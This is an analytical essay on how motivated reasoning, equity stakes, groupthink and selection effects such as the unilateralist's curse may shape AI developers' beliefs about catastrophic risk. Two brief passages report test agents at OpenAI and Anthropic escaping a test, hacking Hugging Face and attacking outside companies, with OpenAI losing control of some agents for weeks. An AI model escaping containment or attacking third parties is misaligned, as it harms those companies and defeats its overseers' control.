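# How motivated reasoning and selection shape the beliefs of AI developers

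## How interest and selection can shape what people believe

Motivated reasoning and selection effects can both leave a group holding beliefs that suit its position. In motivated reasoning, a person's desire for a conclusion to be true influences how they seek, weigh or remember evidence, which makes them more likely to reach it. A selection effect occurs when people with certain beliefs are more likely to join a group, stay in it or rise within it, so those beliefs can become common in the group without anyone changing their mind. Both matter when deciding how much to trust AI developers (the researchers, engineers and decision-makers at the companies that build the most capable AI systems) to judge the dangers of their own work.

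Those judgements differ widely even among people who have done similar jobs. Jacob Coxon researched training methods at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies, and left in September 2026, saying that neither was acting responsibly (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%, but did not resign. A month later Irving (2026), who had worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave a figure of about 50% in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*.

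Suppose another researcher at one of these companies says the risk is worth taking. A listener can't tell from that statement alone why the researcher made it. The evidence may support the view, and the researcher may have read it well. A salary and shares may have made the reassuring arguments easier to accept. The researcher may have held the view since university, and would never have applied otherwise. Or the researcher may privately think the risk is too high, but say the opposite because the company is about to sell shares to the public.

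### Motivated reasoning and its neighbours

*The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990), the classic account, distinguishes accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer whatever it is, from directional goals, where a person wants a particular answer. Someone with a directional goal cannot simply adopt the answer they want. They try to build a case for it that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and if they can't, they give the answer up. But their goal influences which facts come to mind and which rules of inference seem to apply. Because they don't notice this influence, they keep what Kunda, borrowing a phrase from earlier researchers, called an "illusion of objectivity".

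Wishful thinking is cruder than motivated reasoning, because the appeal of an idea directly makes it seem more likely. In *The Mechanics of Motivated Reasoning*, Epley and Gilovich (2016) object to the saying that people believe what they want to believe, because reasoning comes between the wanting and the believing. MacCoun (1998), in *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results*, likewise reported only weak support for pure wishful thinking. So owning shares in an AI company will probably not persuade a competent engineer that the risk is zero if the engineer could not defend that figure to colleagues. But it can influence which defensible estimate the engineer chooses, and defensible estimates vary widely for a technology that nobody has built yet.

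People can show confirmation bias even about beliefs they have no wish to be true. Nickerson (1998), in *Confirmation Bias*, defines it as seeking or interpreting evidence in ways partial to a belief or hypothesis one already has, usually without knowing it. In a well-known puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason, people with no stake in the answer see the numbers 2-4-6 and have to find the rule behind them. Many guess "successive even numbers", test only further runs of even numbers, are told each time that the run fits, and never discover that the rule was, say, any three numbers in ascending order. A developer who has thought for ten years that AI will prove manageable may likewise read each new result as support for that view, as may a critic with an equally long-held belief that it will prove lethal.

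Lying is a separate matter, and outsiders tend to suspect it too quickly. MacCoun distinguishes deliberate distortion, such as fraud or one-sided advocacy, from unintentional biases, only some of which are driven by a wish. Tobacco research shows that one cannot infer scientists' beliefs from their funding. Surveys found that most scientists sponsored by tobacco companies acknowledged that smoking is addictive and causes lung cancer. MacCoun had expected otherwise, and he adds that this does not excuse their professional conduct. The case is less reassuring about AI than it seems, because the evidence on smoking by then left little room for wishful thinking.

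There is also a kind of disagreement that involves no distortion. Anyone who has to turn a probability into a yes-or-no verdict needs a threshold, and MacCoun gives a simple formula for it:

p* = u(FP) / [u(FN) + u(FP)]

Here u(FP) is how much a person minds a false alarm and u(FN) is how much they mind a missed danger. Take the claim "this system is too dangerous to build". Someone who thinks building a dangerous system is nine times as bad as abandoning a safe one should accept the claim once its probability passes 1/(9 + 1), or 10%. Someone who minds both errors equally should wait until it passes 50%. If both put the probability at 30%, the first should accept the claim and the second should not, even though neither has misread the evidence. According to MacCoun, this reasoning can justify different verdicts, but not different judgments of how strong the same data are. Interest can still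 influence the verdict, since a person who holds shares in the company has a private reason to mind a false alarm more.

### Where a wish can act on evidence

What people want to be true can influence their beliefs at several stages of reasoning, and the evidence for each is uneven. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) reviews the research stage by stage. Studies find that people generally prefer to seek information that agrees with their views, and that even experts do this, such as clinical psychologists making diagnoses. The strength of this preference varies a good deal, partly because people also read opposing arguments in order to rebut them. The effect on memory is small and inconsistent, again because people have reason to remember an inconvenient fact if they expect to have to answer it.

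The clearest evidence concerns how critically people examine claims. Dawson, Gilovich and Regan describe two standards in *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task*. People ask "Can I believe this?" when they welcome a claim and "Must I believe this?" when they don't. Almost any claim has some support and almost any study has a flaw, so the question people ask strongly influences what they conclude.

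In their 2002 experiment, 44 Cornell undergraduates filled in a questionnaire that classed them as high or low in "emotional lability", roughly how strong and changeable their feelings are. Each student then tested a claim that everyone of one emotional type in a group of monks and rabbis had died early. Four cards represented four of the men, with the man's type on one side and an early or late death on the other, and the student chose two to turn over. The right choice was the card showing the type in question and the card showing a late death, because only those two could prove the claim false. Of the students whose claim implied an early death for people like themselves, 46% chose correctly, compared with 10% of those whose claim concerned the other type.

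The students who wanted to escape a conclusion reasoned better than the rest, which makes this sort of bias hard to spot. MacCoun describes an older experiment in which expert reviewers received manuscripts with identical methods but different results. Reviewers who disliked the results were more likely to notice a real, unintended mistake in the manuscript. An AI researcher who criticizes a paper on loss of control may likewise find real errors in it. The bias lies in accepting other papers without the same scrutiny, which nobody can see by checking the criticism alone.

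People's beliefs can depend as much on when they stop looking for evidence as on how they look for it. Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* recounts two experiments by Peter Ditto and David Lopez. In one, subjects put saliva on a strip of paper that supposedly tested for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Some were told that green meant illness and others that it meant health, but the strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. Those hoping for green waited much longer before accepting the result. In the other, subjects judged a student's intelligence from a series of cards, most of which suggested it was low. Those who liked the student kept turning over cards in search of better evidence, while those who disliked the student soon stopped. An AI developer that repeats a safety test after a bad result and releases its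 model after the first good one would be doing the same, even if it ran every test honestly.

Hutmacher and colleagues name three open questions about motivated reasoning: what triggers it, which mental processes produce it, and how to tell whether a given bias came from a wish. On the first, some psychologists hold that a material stake triggers it only to the extent that the stake affects a person's sense of who they are. If that is right, a developer who gave up all their shares would still have a motive for bias, because they would want to justify their career. The third question is the hardest because people mostly want their existing beliefs to be true. A reader who readily accepts a study that supports their view may be following a wish or may just find the result plausible.

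Kunda's research on caffeine was an early attempt to separate the effects of motivation from those of prior beliefs. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little by an article on its dangers to women. Men who consumed a lot presumably had the same prior beliefs about caffeine but nothing to fear from the article, and they showed no such resistance. The gap among women appeared only when the article described the danger as serious. This design requires a comparison group with the same prior beliefs but no stake. Such people are scarce among AI developers, which is one reason experiments that assign stakes at random are such important evidence.

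### Selection without a change of mind

A group's beliefs can also shift when its membership changes, and selection begins with who applies. Joe Carlsmith moved from the funder Open Philanthropy to Anthropic in November 2025. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* explains the decision at length, and one of the first objections it addresses is that Anthropic does more harm than good. Carlsmith judged the company a net good in expectation, with less certainty than one would like, and thought taking the job might be right even if that judgement was wrong. Most people who find such objections persuasive never apply. Selection does not make everyone's views the same, however, and Carlsmith expected to be substantially more worried about misaligned AI than the median colleague.

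Hiring and promotion can also shape which beliefs are common in a company, because managers may prefer people who share their view of its purpose. This would presumably favour people who are less concerned, but Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic, wrote in response to Coxon that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". That is one insider's impression, and it does not show whether seniority makes people more concerned or whether concerned people joined early and stayed.

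Departures can change a group's average belief even if no one changes their mind. If nine researchers put the risk at 10% and a tenth puts it at 50%, their average is 14%. If the tenth resigns, the average falls to 10%. Outsiders who rely on public statements also hear mainly from people with a reason to speak, because they are more likely to see a resignation letter or a chief executive's interview than to learn the opinion of an engineer who says nothing publicly.

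### The convictions at issue

Interest and selection might have shaped several kinds of belief, most obviously beliefs about how much risk is acceptable. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 10–25%, according to NDTV's *AI Could Kill All Humans*, and also promises a world without poverty or disease. Whether the benefits justify the risk depends on how likely things are to go badly, how large the benefits would be, and who is entitled to take the risk for everyone else.

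Another belief, the race belief, is that others will build the technology anyway, so holding back achieves little or makes things worse. In a post quoted in Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech*, Coxon wrote that people at Anthropic "believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". Mint's *Anthropic's warnings of a possible AI doom scenario are out of whack* cites the company's June 2026 argument that a slowdown would be good in itself, but could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. The race belief combines a claim about rivals with the more flattering claim that one's own company would be the safer winner.

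People often confuse the race belief with inevitability, the stronger claim that advanced AI will arrive whatever anyone does, alone or jointly. A person can accept the race belief and still reject inevitability. In July 2026, more than a thousand technology employees, including Amodei, asked Washington to support a coordinated slowdown, which would make little sense if they thought restraint was impossible.

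Two further convictions are philosophical. The first is successionism, the view that AI replacing humanity would be good, deserved or inevitable. People who hold it believe they have less to lose if control of AI fails. The second, which often underlies the first, concerns metaethics, the study of what moral claims are about and whether they can be true. Someone who believes that moral truths exist independently of anyone's attitudes, and that any sufficiently intelligent mind would discover and act on them, has less reason to fear a superintelligence than someone who thinks human values are an accident of history that a machine has no reason to share.

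None of these beliefs can be tested quickly. Someone who overrates their athletic talent finds out at the next race, and Hutmacher and colleagues treat that kind of contact with reality as one of the main limits on motivated reasoning. No similar event reveals a wrong estimate of the chance of extinction. The lack of a test makes distortion easier, but it does not show that distortion has happened, and a belief that suits its holder may still be true.

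### Influence, selection and strategic statement

In an invented example, a large pool of people who might work at an AI company put the risk of catastrophe at 20% on average. The half who join average 12% before they start and 9% after some time inside. The half who stay out average 28% throughout. The final gap between the groups is 19 points, of which 16 existed before anyone started work and are due to selection. The other three points, the joiners' fall from 12% to 9%, are an influence effect, which is a change in belief that comes from being in a role or having a stake. A visitor who surveys both groups only at the end may well attribute the whole gap to working at the company.

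If the staff then tell journalists 5%, the public gap widens to 23 points. The extra four points come from strategic statement, which is saying something for its effect, whether or not the speaker believes it. Such statements can also be meant to alarm. Some sceptics suspect that companies preparing to go public gain from dire warnings, because these make the technology look powerful and worth investing in.

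Even the three points of influence are not yet evidence of motivated reasoning. Staff may have learned something true from results that outsiders do not see, and they may also have picked up their colleagues' views. Carlsmith worried separately about pressure on what one says in public, about a company that might be an echo chamber, and about salary and equity (shares, or rights to shares, in one's employer). The starting figure of 12% may also be biased, since a candidate who badly wants the job has a stake before the first interview. An estimate made public well before then, as Carlsmith's were, is a better baseline than one recalled afterwards. Formal models of selection show that the 16 points due to selection can arise without anyone reasoning badly.

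Each cause needs a different remedy. Changing how the company pays its staff might recover the three points, but would do little about the sixteen unless it also changed who applied. Recovering those would require recruiting people who disagree with the company or giving outsiders a say in its decisions. Neither step would affect the four points of strategic statement, which anonymous surveys and protection for employees who speak out are more likely to recover. Treating the wrong cause can also make matters worse. If critics persuade the most worried candidates to refuse jobs at the company because working there might change their minds, the average estimate among its staff will fall further.

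## The case that money, status and role bend developers' judgement

An honest, careful person can join an AI company and still come to believe what the job requires them to believe. People who think this has happened to AI developers base their case on how anyone reasons about a hard question, the unusual rewards of working at these companies, and what happens when colleagues with the same stake reason together.

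### Room for a wish to act

Thinking about AI risk involves many small choices, such as which paper to open, which objection to take seriously and which expert to trust. A thought that threatens a valued belief feels slightly unpleasant even before the person examines it, because it may mean admitting an error and redoing a lot of work, so their attention drifts elsewhere. Experiments usually find only a modest bias at any one step, but each step influences what the person considers next. As an illustration, suppose the evidence supports a 20% risk of catastrophe, and a developer's wish to keep working lowers their estimate of the odds by a tenth at each of five steps. Their estimate of the risk falls to about 13%, though no single step looked unreasonable. Nobody has measured how such biases combine over years of thought, so the real total effect could be much smaller or larger.

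How a person sets out the problem may matter more than any of these steps. In 2022 Carlsmith listed six things that would all have to happen for power-seeking AI to cause a disaster, and multiplied their probabilities to get about 5%. The same year another AI safety researcher, Nate Soares, listed things that would all have to go right to avoid a disaster, and put the risk above 90%. The choice of list alone can produce much of this difference. Six steps with a 60% chance each have about a 5% chance of all happening, so the risk is about 5% if they are steps to disaster and 95% if they are steps to safety. A developer who wants reassurance can get a low estimate without fudging any number, just by finding it more natural to list the steps to disaster. Someone who takes pride in facing grim truths may prefer to list the steps to safety.

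Developers also have to judge systems they built themselves. People tend to escalate their commitment to a failing course once they have invested in it, and Keil and colleagues found in 2000 that software teams are prone to this. A team that has spent two years on a powerful design may keep patching it when a safer one would mean starting again. Bornstein's 1989 review of 208 experiments found that repeated exposure to something reliably makes people like it more, and developers work with their models all day. People also overestimate their control over events, an illusion Langer described in 1975, and developers of advanced AI might lose control of their systems.

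Optimism bias may also lead developers to think that a competitor's system is more dangerous than their own, much as most people think they are less likely than their peers to get cancer or get divorced. Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis* describes an apparent case from July 2026. OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, and researchers at Anthropic at first took this as proof that their own approach was safer. By the end of the month, Anthropic had disclosed that its own test agents had attacked outside companies.

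Some of these biases do not depend on what people want to believe. Repeated exposure affects even people with nothing at stake. People also struggle to feel the difference between a thousand deaths and a billion, so they may overrate a catastrophe as well as underrate it. A developer could therefore misjudge the danger through habit alone, and giving up their shares would not correct the error.

### The stakes in late 2026

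Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Weinberg reports in *Anthropic's IPO turns tech researchers into overnight millionaires* that each of the seven founders owned a stake worth more than $20 billion. Someone who had received options on $1 million of stock in 2024 stood to receive about $66 million on average. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires* cites a CNBC calculation that the 5,300 staff held an average of about $44 million each at the offer price.

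Holdings vary widely around the average, and the company's filing does not show who owns what. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO set to make thousands of employees millionaires* (2026) reports one firm's estimate that 598 employees besides the founders would each hold at least $100 million. Another firm estimated that about 2,800 current and former staff could each hold at least $1 million in shares they had already earned. Staff outside research also benefit. In 2024 Anthropic advertised a job managing calendars and expense claims, and described equity as "a major component of the total compensation".

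Stock options give staff reasons to stay and to hope the share price rises. An option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price. For Anthropic's option holders that price averaged $2.91, so they gain almost the full value of each share. Reuters found that they had paper gains of $119 billion at the end of September. Of this, $73 billion had vested, meaning the holders had worked there long enough to keep it. Anyone who resigned would normally lose their part of the other $46 billion. Staff could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading, and up to 35% more after the company's 2026 results.

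Selling shares early, the cautious choice, has also cost staff money. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026) reports that staff could sell shares at $25.91 each in April 2026. That was less than a third of November's offer price of $83.

OpenAI has yet to list, so its employees' largest gains may lie ahead. It has already let them sell some shares, including about $7 billion in a 2026 buyback that valued the company at $852 billion, according to Mint's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion ahead of potential IPO*. Its latest financing valued it at $1.25 trillion, but Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026) reported that November revenue was nearly 20% below the company's own outlook. The listing has slipped from 2026 to the first half of 2027, according to Exame's *OpenAI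 enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026). Before the listing, a long delay for safety reasons would come at a bad time for everyone who hopes to sell.

If news of such a delay cut Anthropic's share price by a tenth from the offer price, the average employee would lose $4.4 million. That sum can make some conclusions of a safety report more welcome than others, even if the employee isn't thinking about it while reading. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would "not bend to either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic's 5,300 employees are worth over $50 million each after blockbuster IPO*, 2026), but such a promise can protect only against pressure that people notice.

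Esteem is harder to measure than money, but staff plainly admire colleagues who make things work. In September 2026, OpenAI said that an internal model had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, and its researchers phoned one another in excitement. The Hindustan Times also reports that the company had tried the problem after hearing rumours that Anthropic had already solved it, and that people inside the company saw the result as a victory in the race. A former Pentagon official who spent three months at Anthropic in 2024 told Weinberg he was awed by what staff posted on internal channels, including a demonstration of AI buying a sweatshirt online. A researcher who shows that a launch should wait has nothing comparable to share, because the accident the delay prevented never happens. These are anecdotes, though, and a team whose job is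 to find dangers may well admire whoever finds the worst one.

### What the job does to speech and belief

Carlsmith anticipated many of these pressures and tried to limit them before joining Anthropic. The company would have to approve public writing about Carlsmith's work there, but Carlsmith could publish freely on other subjects, including AI in general, while making clear that the views were personal. No agreement could cover the informal pressures. Employees of AI companies face extra scrutiny for anything they write about AI, know things they can't reveal, and are usually busy. Each of these makes it easier to stay silent, which distorts what outsiders hear even if the employees' beliefs don't change.

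Beliefs may also shift, since people absorb the views of those around them. Carlsmith had already published detailed opinions on AI risk and planned to stay in touch with people who disagreed, but would not promise never to move closer to the views of colleagues at Anthropic. Carlsmith saw no strong enough reason to distrust conclusions not yet reached. That seems right, because a researcher should be able to learn from colleagues. But if Carlsmith's estimate of the risk falls in a few years, it will be hard for anyone, including Carlsmith, to tell whether the cause was evidence or the influence of colleagues.

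Carlsmith intended to live in a way that would make it easy to leave Anthropic, or to watch its shares lose value. A reader asked why someone who would help shape the character of Anthropic's models should accept equity at all. Carlsmith conceded that the conflict of interest was real but took the equity for the time being, citing the good that donations could do, as well as security, freedom and perhaps the cost of raising children.

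In the same discussion with Carlsmith, another Anthropic employee wrote that equity hardly affected their judgement and that their social and professional surroundings distorted it far more. They thought that choosing to live in Berkeley or San Francisco easily mattered ten times as much. They had pledged half their shares to charity, but pointed out that they would have a stake even without shares, because their colleagues would give far larger sums to similar causes if the company did well. Even an employee with no shares could want it to prosper for that reason. Another reader replied that people are not aware of everything that influences them, much as Kunda argued. The employee's testimony can't show that money has little effect, but their point about charity suggests that people who want money only for good causes can still be biased by it.

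### Why accuracy pays one person so little

People have less reason to bend a belief when being wrong would cost them dearly. An illustration with invented numbers shows how this might work. Let p be the risk of catastrophe that the evidence supports, and q the risk that a person believes in. Worry costs the person w for each unit of q, through dread, friction with colleagues or the nagging sense that they ought to quit. Error costs them c(q − p)², so small mistakes are cheap and large ones are not. Their total cost is wq + c(q − p)², which is lowest when w + 2c(q − p) = 0, or

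q = p − w/(2c)

With p = 0.20, w = 0.2 and c = 1, belief falls to 0.10, half of what the evidence supports. Doubling c to 2 raises it to 0.15. The calculation only describes where the two pulls would balance, and nobody does it in their head.

For most AI developers c is probably low, even though they would die in a catastrophe along with everyone else. One engineer's opinion rarely changes what a company does, and when it does, nearly all the harm from a mistake falls on other people. If c would be 100 for someone who felt all of that harm, and the engineer feels a hundredth of it, the first person would put the risk at 0.199 and the engineer would put it at 0.10. A chief executive's beliefs have far more effect on events, which should raise c, but a chief executive also has more to lose by stopping, which raises w. Since only the ratio of c to w matters, power could make a person's beliefs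 either more or less accurate.

Money gives developers an indirect reason to lower their estimates of risk. Developers who think the risk is high may lose money if they act on that belief. Their shares may fall if they persuade the company to slow down, and they may forfeit some of them by resigning. Privately holding the belief doesn't lower the shares' value. Someone who can believe in a 20% risk and keep working with a clear conscience therefore loses little money by believing it, and has little reason to lower the estimate.

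### When denial spreads

Colleagues can make the truth more painful to face. Bénabou (2013), in *Groupthink*, built an economic model of when this happens. The members of a group work on a joint project, and all of them see the same news about it, good or bad. Each then decides whether to put in effort, which has a cost. A member eventually receives

U = θ[αe + (1 − α)E]

Here e is 1 if the member puts in effort and 0 if not, and E is the average effort of the others. The project's value θ is θH after good news and θL after bad. The fraction 1 − α measures how much each member's payoff depends on the others. While they wait for the outcome, members also feel hope or dread in proportion to what they expect, so they have a reason to explain bad news away. But doing so leads them to put effort into a project they should have dropped. The less that mistake hurts them, the more bad news they suppress.

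The sign of θL determines whether one member's denial encourages denial in the others. If θL is above zero, carrying on after bad news still does the others some good, as when a losing sports team keeps trying. Colleagues' optimism then makes the bad news less bad, so each member finds it easier to accept. If θL is below zero, carrying on does harm. Accepting the bad news then also means accepting that deluded colleagues are about to do damage, which gives each member more reason to deny it. Bénabou calls this "Mutually Assured Delusion".

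The pull can be so strong that the same group, with the same news, could settle into either shared realism or shared denial. Writing h for the probability of good news, this is possible when

(1 − h)(θH − θL) < (1 − α)(−θL)

The left side reflects the temptation to deny bad news whatever the others do, and the right side is the loss that the others' denial would inflict. Suppose good news has a 90% chance and makes the project worth 10, bad news makes it worth −20, and half of each member's fate depends on the others. The left side is then 0.1 × 30 = 3 and the right side is 0.5 × 20 = 10. For people with a middling sensitivity to hope and dread, shared realism and shared denial can both last. If everyone faces the bad news, they all stop and lose nothing. If the others press on, a lone realist has to live with expecting to lose 10. If only a tenth of each member's fate depended on the others,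 the right side would be 2, and the two outcomes could no longer both last.

Bénabou concluded that collective delusion is most likely in enterprises that use a new and complex technology, are usually profitable and carry a small chance of disaster, especially when their members cannot easily leave. AI companies fit that description closely, since unvested shares and a reputation tied to the firm make it hard to leave. In Bénabou's model, a group in denial does not welcome a colleague who brings the bad news up again, and if members' fates are tied closely enough, worse news can push a realistic group into denial. Beliefs also spread from leaders to staff, because leaders' mistakes hurt staff more than staff's mistakes hurt leaders. Carlsmith had heard complaints that Anthropic suffers from groupthink and overrates its readiness to put safety before profit, and that its leaders help to cause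 this, but found them hard to assess from outside.

Something similar can happen across an industry. In Bénabou's version for markets, investors with large holdings see warning signs, and each one who keeps investing makes the eventual crash deeper. A deeper crash makes further investment more costly, but it also increases the loss that investors would have to admit on their existing holdings if they were realistic. When those holdings are large and hard to sell, the second effect can outweigh the first, and a mania follows. In AI, such holdings would include half-built data centres, specialised careers and the roughly $750 billion of computing power that OpenAI has committed to buy, according to the Hindustan Times. If the model is right, employees should become more sober about their company's prospects once a listing lets them sell their shares, but not necessarily about extinction, because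 they can't sell their exposure to that risk.

For the same reason, the model cannot show that developers are more deluded than anyone else. If a catastrophe would harm everyone, bystanders also depend on the developers' judgement and have a similar motive to ignore the danger. Bénabou lists global warming among the problems that might produce denial across a whole society.

There was little evidence for the model when it appeared. Bénabou knew of no formal study of motivated reasoning in a whole firm or market, and relied largely on case studies and official inquiries. The strongest evidence came from the American housing bubble. Cheng and colleagues had found that mid-level managers who packaged mortgages into securities were more likely to buy a house at the peak than property lawyers or analysts of other industries, and slower to sell as prices fell. These managers risked their own money,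 so they presumably believed in the market their pay depended on. But they may have been optimistic about housing before they chose the job.

### Where the case runs into trouble

Engineers who overrate a model find out quickly, when it fails a test or customers complain. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein agreed in 2009 that expert intuition deserves trust where the environment is regular and experts get plenty of practice with rapid, clear feedback. Chess and firefighting meet those conditions, and guessing how the next model will handle a coding task probably does too, but predicting the long-run effects of superintelligence does not. If self-interest bends developers' judgement, it should therefore do so unevenly, leaving them sober about the next product and hopeful about where the products lead. Judgements about safety failures fall somewhere between these two cases. OpenAI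 lost control of some of its agents for weeks in the summer of 2026, according to the Hindustan Times, but within two months the heads of four leading AI companies had agreed that development needed to slow.

Many developers also hold beliefs that are inconvenient for people in their position. Amodei's 10–25% and Hubinger's figure of more than 10% are higher than one would expect from people in denial about the risk. When Carlsmith joined Anthropic, he put the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits and thought that Anthropic itself might help to cause the disaster. Drake Thomas, who works on safety at the company, wrote in September that he would "burn my equity to the ground in a heartbeat" for a 1% better chance of survival. No one has offered him that trade, but it would be an odd thing to volunteer if his shares determined his views.

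A high estimate can still be too low. The biased person in the illustration put the risk at 10%, which sounds alarming, but the evidence supported 20%. Nobody knows the right figure for AI, so we can't tell from the size of an estimate whether the person who holds it is biased.

Motivated reasoning may also affect whether developers think stopping would achieve anything. In Bénabou's model, realists stop working when the news is bad, so developers who see a serious risk and carry on fit the model only if they also hold the race belief, that stopping would achieve little. Carlsmith thinks that the medical and economic benefits of superintelligence do not currently justify the danger, and that the only viable justification for trying to build it is that someone else might do so instead. He warns in the same post that people can misuse this argument because they want "to be part of the action".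 The race belief would be a convenient one to distort, since it allows a person to estimate the danger honestly and still keep the job.

If that reply is accepted, a low estimate counts as denial and a high one as a sign that the denial has moved elsewhere, so nothing a developer believes could count against the theory. To be testable, the theory has to predict who will believe what. In its crudest form, it predicts that those with the most money at stake will worry least. Weinberg notes that the people at Anthropic who stood to gain most were the 940 or so who had joined by the end of 2024. But Marks's impression was that concern there rises with seniority. Seniority is only a rough guide to who joined early, but that impression fits poorly with the idea that shares bend beliefs. It fits better with the idea that colleagues have more influence than money, or that the most worried people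 were among the first to apply.

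## The case that selection explains developers' beliefs without bias

Suppose that everyone able to work on advanced AI studied the evidence honestly and decided whether building it would do more good than harm. They would disagree, because the evidence is thin and people start from different assumptions. Those in favour would found or join AI companies, and those against would find other work. The people at the companies would then sincerely think the risk is worth taking, even if pay, shares and colleagues had never influenced their views.

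On this view, developers can hold beliefs that suit their position without anyone deceiving themselves. Those beliefs may still be false, because when any one of several groups can go ahead alone, the group that does so will often be the one that made the largest mistake.

### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) analyses situations where any one of several parties can take a step that affects everyone. The party that most overestimates the step's value tends to decide for all, a problem the paper calls the unilateralist's curse. In the paper's model, every party wants what is best for everyone and is as likely to underestimate the step's value as to overestimate it, so the problem can arise without greed or wishful thinking.

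Economists already knew of a similar problem in auctions, the winner's curse. Even when the bidders' guesses at an item's value are accurate on average, the item goes to the highest bidder, whose guess is usually too high. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, notes that every other participant may think the winner paid too much.

In the model, a project has a true value V*, which is negative if the project does more harm than good. Each of N groups estimates V* with an independent random error and builds if its estimate is above zero. If F(x) is the probability that an error is smaller than x, the chance that at least one group builds a harmful project is

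P = 1 − F(−V*)^N

Suppose a project has a true value of −1, and the errors in groups' estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of estimates fall within 1 of the truth. A group builds only if its error is greater than +1. The probability of an error below +1 is 0.841, so a single group has a 16% chance of building. The chance that at least one group builds is 58% with five groups (1 − 0.841^5) and 82% with ten.

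The groups that build estimate the project's value at +0.53 on average, while the average estimate across all groups is −1. An interviewer who met only the builders would find sincere people who had used the same methods as everyone else. Examining their motives would not reveal the error, which appears only when their estimates are compared with those of the groups that chose not to build.

The physicist Joseph Rotblat faced a choice of this kind in 1939, after noticing that splitting uranium released more neutrons than it took to start the process, which made an enormously powerful bomb possible. Rotblat at first decided to tell nobody, and other physicists may well have made the same discovery and kept quiet too. He had no financial stake in a bomb, but when war broke out, the belief that the Germans were probably working on one persuaded him to confide in colleagues. According to Bostrom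 and colleagues, this set off Britain's atomic bomb project. Rotblat later left the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the bomb, after concluding that the German threat had been smaller than it seemed.

If five groups voted and built the −1 project only when a majority favoured it, the chance of it being built would fall from 58% to 3%. But Bostrom and colleagues point out that such a vote can leave out people who could have built the project but never acquired the means because they thought it a bad idea. If a hundred groups considered the −1 project at the start, about 84 would decide against it and never hire the engineers or buy the chips. A vote some years later among the 16 or so that could build it would unanimously favour building it. A poll of today's leading AI companies on whether to build advanced AI would have the same weakness.

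### Shared errors and other people's restraint

The figures above assume that each group errs independently. AI companies surely don't, since they read the same papers and hire one another's staff. If all the groups made the same error, the chance that someone built the −1 project would stay at 16% however many groups there were. If half the variance of each group's error were shared, the chance would be about 41% with five groups and 54% with ten. Shared errors therefore weaken the curse, but they also make a vote less useful, because when the shared error is optimistic, most groups are too optimistic at once.

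*The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the same argument, treats optimism bias as separate from the curse, but the two can combine. If every group overrated the −1 project by half a point on top of its random error, the chance that at least one of five would build it would rise from 58% to 84%. So if money or status does bias developers' judgement slightly, selection can greatly increase the effect on what happens. A pessimistic bias gives only limited protection. If ten groups each underrated the project by half a point, at least one would still build it about half the time.

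Groups can also learn from each other's restraint. Bostrom and colleagues work through a case in which the true values of projects are spread around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A group with an estimate of +0.53 should expect a true value of only about +0.26, because extreme estimates are partly luck. If it then learns that one equally well-informed rival reached an estimate below zero and so declined to proceed, its expectation should fall to about −0.12, which is enough to reverse its decision.

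Groups that can't see one another's decisions can still protect themselves by requiring a higher estimate before they build. In the same case, the best rule for two groups is to build only if the estimate is above 0.54, and for four groups the threshold is 1. At least one of four groups following this rule would build the −1 project about 9% of the time, instead of 50%, and would still build a project worth +1 about 94% of the time. The blog post *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* objects to treating the curse as a flaw in all agents, since rational ones would act more cautiously. Scientists have sometimes been this cautious. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety together. They kept to the agreement until a conference at Asilomar produced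 guidelines in February 1975.

This counts against the claim that selection involves no faulty reasoning. A developer who knows that other able people considered the same project and declined it, but gives their refusal no weight, is making a mistake, though perhaps an innocent one. Those who declined mostly did so quietly, by taking other jobs, while rival companies announce every new model, so a developer looking for other informed opinions mainly sees people who also chose to build. But a developer's wishes can also influence how much weight they give a critic's refusal, so motivated reasoning may explain why they never correct the mistake.

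### How choosing makes people confident

Something like the curse can also affect one person choosing alone. Van den Steen (2004), in *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)*, showed that a person who picks whichever action seems most likely to succeed will tend to pick one whose chances they overrate. Suppose a graduate compares ten careers, each with a true 50% chance of doing some good. If the errors in the graduate's estimates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the favourite will seem to have a 65% chance on average. With only two careers to compare, it would seem to have 56%. A friend who compared the same ten careers and made independent errors would, on average, give the graduate's favourite a 50% chance and their own favourite 65%, so each would think the other had chosen less well.

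Van den Steen used this mechanism to derive several other beliefs that look like vanity. People will disproportionately expect to outperform others, overestimate their control over the outcome, and credit success to their own choice while blaming failure on circumstances. After an accident, a researcher who joined a company because its safety methods seemed sound has reason to suspect bad luck, while an outsider who thought less of the methods has reason to suspect them. The Anthropic researchers who first saw OpenAI's escaped agents as proof that their own approach was safer may have reasoned this way, since people who trust a company's approach are more likely to work there.

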